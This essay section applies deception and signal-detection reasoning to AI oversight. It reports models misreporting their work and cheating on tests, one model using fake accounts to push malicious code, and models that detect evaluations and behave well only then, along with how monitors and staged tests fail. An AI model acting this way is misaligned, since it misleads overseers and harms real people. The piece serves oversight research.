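Heuer's advice to consider several explanations, including honest error, carries over very well. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) says that monitoring should detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. In peralice's tests, an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating. Peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, based on what the model said about its work. Comparing the model's statements with its code showed that Fable 5.2 had given slightly wrong numbers when describing its solutions, and the differences mattered to what the solutions did.

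That comparison ruled out a faulty grader, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead. Rerunning the task while varying whether the model expects a check may help. Honest mistakes should be about as common either way, while strategic deception should be rarer when the model expects a check. This test won't identify a model that makes false claims out of habit, since the habit may not depend on whether it expects to be checked.

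Random checks are easier to arrange for AI than in war, because a computer can choose what to inspect and the records already exist. They leave a deceiver no completely safe hiding place, as in the inspection game. They also give the overseer an unbiased sample, which targeted searches do not. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The search left out another set in which Claude also had access, and the company found a fourth incident there only after assembling that set for another purpose. Random checks wouldn't have been a good substitute for the search, since inspecting 1% of all transcripts has only a 1% chance of catching any particular one. They work best alongside targeted searches, and to estimate how often those searches miss more common kinds of misconduct.

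Vigilance should rise with the stakes, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If *C* is the cost of wrongly stopping an honest action and *H* is the harm from letting a deceptive one through, an overseer should stop an action when its probability of deception, *p*, satisfies:

p / (1 − p) > C / H

The overseer should act at a 10% probability of a threat if missing it would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and at 0.1% if it would do 999 times as much. Almost nobody could work under the 0.1% rule if every flag stopped an agent, so for dangerous tasks it makes sense to reduce the harm from a false alarm (*C*) by finding a less disruptive response, such as a second check based on different evidence.

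Overseers should decide how closely to watch an agent by what it can access, not by its good record on minor tasks, because a patient deceiver would have a good record too. Duan and colleagues take this principle furthest, saying that developers shouldn't deploy a system, even inside the company, if it can evade the measures meant to control it and could plausibly cause severe harm.

The advice that AI oversight can follow most fully is to set thresholds from measured error rates, though false alarms are easier to measure than misses because honest work is plentiful. If a monitor catches all 60 deceptions that a developer has planted, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%, but only for deceptions like those 60. One group at the FAR.AI workshop wanted researchers to say which kinds of attack a monitor had withstood instead of reporting a simple pass. Participants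 disagreed about whether researchers must also state the balance they intend between false alarms and misses. Seven called this essential, five called it desirable and two said it was neither. One participant suggested requiring it only for detectors in actual use, which seems right because those are the detectors that need a threshold.

The measurements also go out of date. Some models slipped past AISI's action monitor less than 15% of the time, and a developer who set a threshold using those models would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.2. Taylor and colleagues write that some of the properties they track weakened faster than they expected. Each new model therefore needs its own measurements, whereas a wartime analyst could assume that the enemy's general staff was much the same as the year before.

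### When the overseer is the deceiver

Overseers also use deception. To test whether a model is safe, they often invent a situation in which it could cheat or cause harm, seemingly unnoticed. The model is then the target, and deception doctrine works against the overseer, because every file, date and message has to support the false story. A model that can inspect them has many places to look for something that doesn't fit.

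Models increasingly expect to be tested. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, which looks for signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

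The loss to the overseer could be large. The table assumes a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a test that catches 80% of deceptive models that don't recognise it, none that do, and no honest models. The shares in the lower rows match the two figures above only for illustration, because neither study measured how often a deceptive model would recognise a test and behave well as a result.

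| Share of tests a deceptive model recognises | Deceptive models caught | Chance that a model which passes is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2% |
| 43% | 46% | 6% |
| 96% | 3% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the overseer learns almost nothing when the AI passes the test. Similarly, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The post also reports that a later model, Mythos, recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning, so overseers who search the reasoning for signs of suspicion will miss some cases.

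Overseers then have trouble explaining good results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models are better at recognising tests. Overseers can't tell which explanation is right from clean test results alone.

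Tests can still be useful when a model is suspicious. Signal detection also applies to the model, which is trying to detect tests. Its hit rate is the share of tests that it recognises, and its false-alarm rate is the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 96% of real tasks, and behaves well whenever it does, it will behave just as well in real work as it did in the test. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it may misbehave in the other 90%. The model's ability to tell tests from real work makes tests less reliable, so an overseer needs both rates, and the 96% figure gives only the hit rate.

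The Fable 5.2 results are weak evidence that some models may already have this ability. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. But it exploited accidental flaws in a different task, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as an earlier model. Perhaps Fable 5.2 has mainly improved at resisting obvious temptations.

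Developers can try to make a model less suspicious. Duan and colleagues recommend adjusting its activations during safety tests to suppress its awareness of being tested. Wartime deceivers had no comparable control over their targets. The adjustment may show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing, but it might also change the model in other ways. Anthropic takes the opposite approach in its published principles for Claude, letting the model say when it thinks it is being tested but asking it to act "as if the consequences may be real".

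In all four of Anthropic's security incidents, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Nobody meant to mislead the model. Still, an agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, and one that has seen many staged tests may come to believe this without being told.

### The argument for honesty towards AI systems

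Overseers sometimes need an AI to believe them, such as when they tell it that an emergency is real or that it can report a problem without being punished. False statements in tests make true statements like these less credible.

Suppose a model meets 100 strange situations, 10 real and 90 staged, and its overseers always tell it when a situation is real. If they never say this about a staged situation, the model can believe them completely. If they also say it in one staged test out of ten, the model will hear it 19 times, 10 of them truthfully, so it should give the statement a 53% chance of being true. If they say it in every test, the statement carries no information and the chance falls to 10%. A model that has learned to doubt the statement may treat a real emergency as another test.

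A wartime deceiver could keep an old trick secret for decades, but AI researchers usually publish theirs, and later models may learn about them. A company's future models may therefore also learn of its reputation for honesty or for staging situations. This practical argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have interests that a lie could harm.

An overseer can also deter misbehaviour honestly, by announcing that it checks a certain share of tasks at random and keeping secret only which tasks it picks. Fable 5.2's cheating fell by about four fifths after a single sentence about measuring behaviour, which suggests that such notices can work on some models. But OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so a notice could improve agents' behaviour while making them harder to monitor.

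If overseers were completely honest with a model, they would have to give up staged tests, and would then learn how it handles temptation only when real harm was possible. European rules favour keeping such tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to test models in ways that minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

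A workable compromise would be for overseers to say openly that they stage tests, but not when, and to rule out certain lies altogether. For example, they could promise never to make false offers of protection to a model that reports a problem, or reserve a special mark for messages that are always true. Outsiders would have to be unable to forge the mark, and overseers could never use it in a staged test, however useful the test. A model would also need a reason to believe the promise, and the only good one would be a long record of overseers keeping it.
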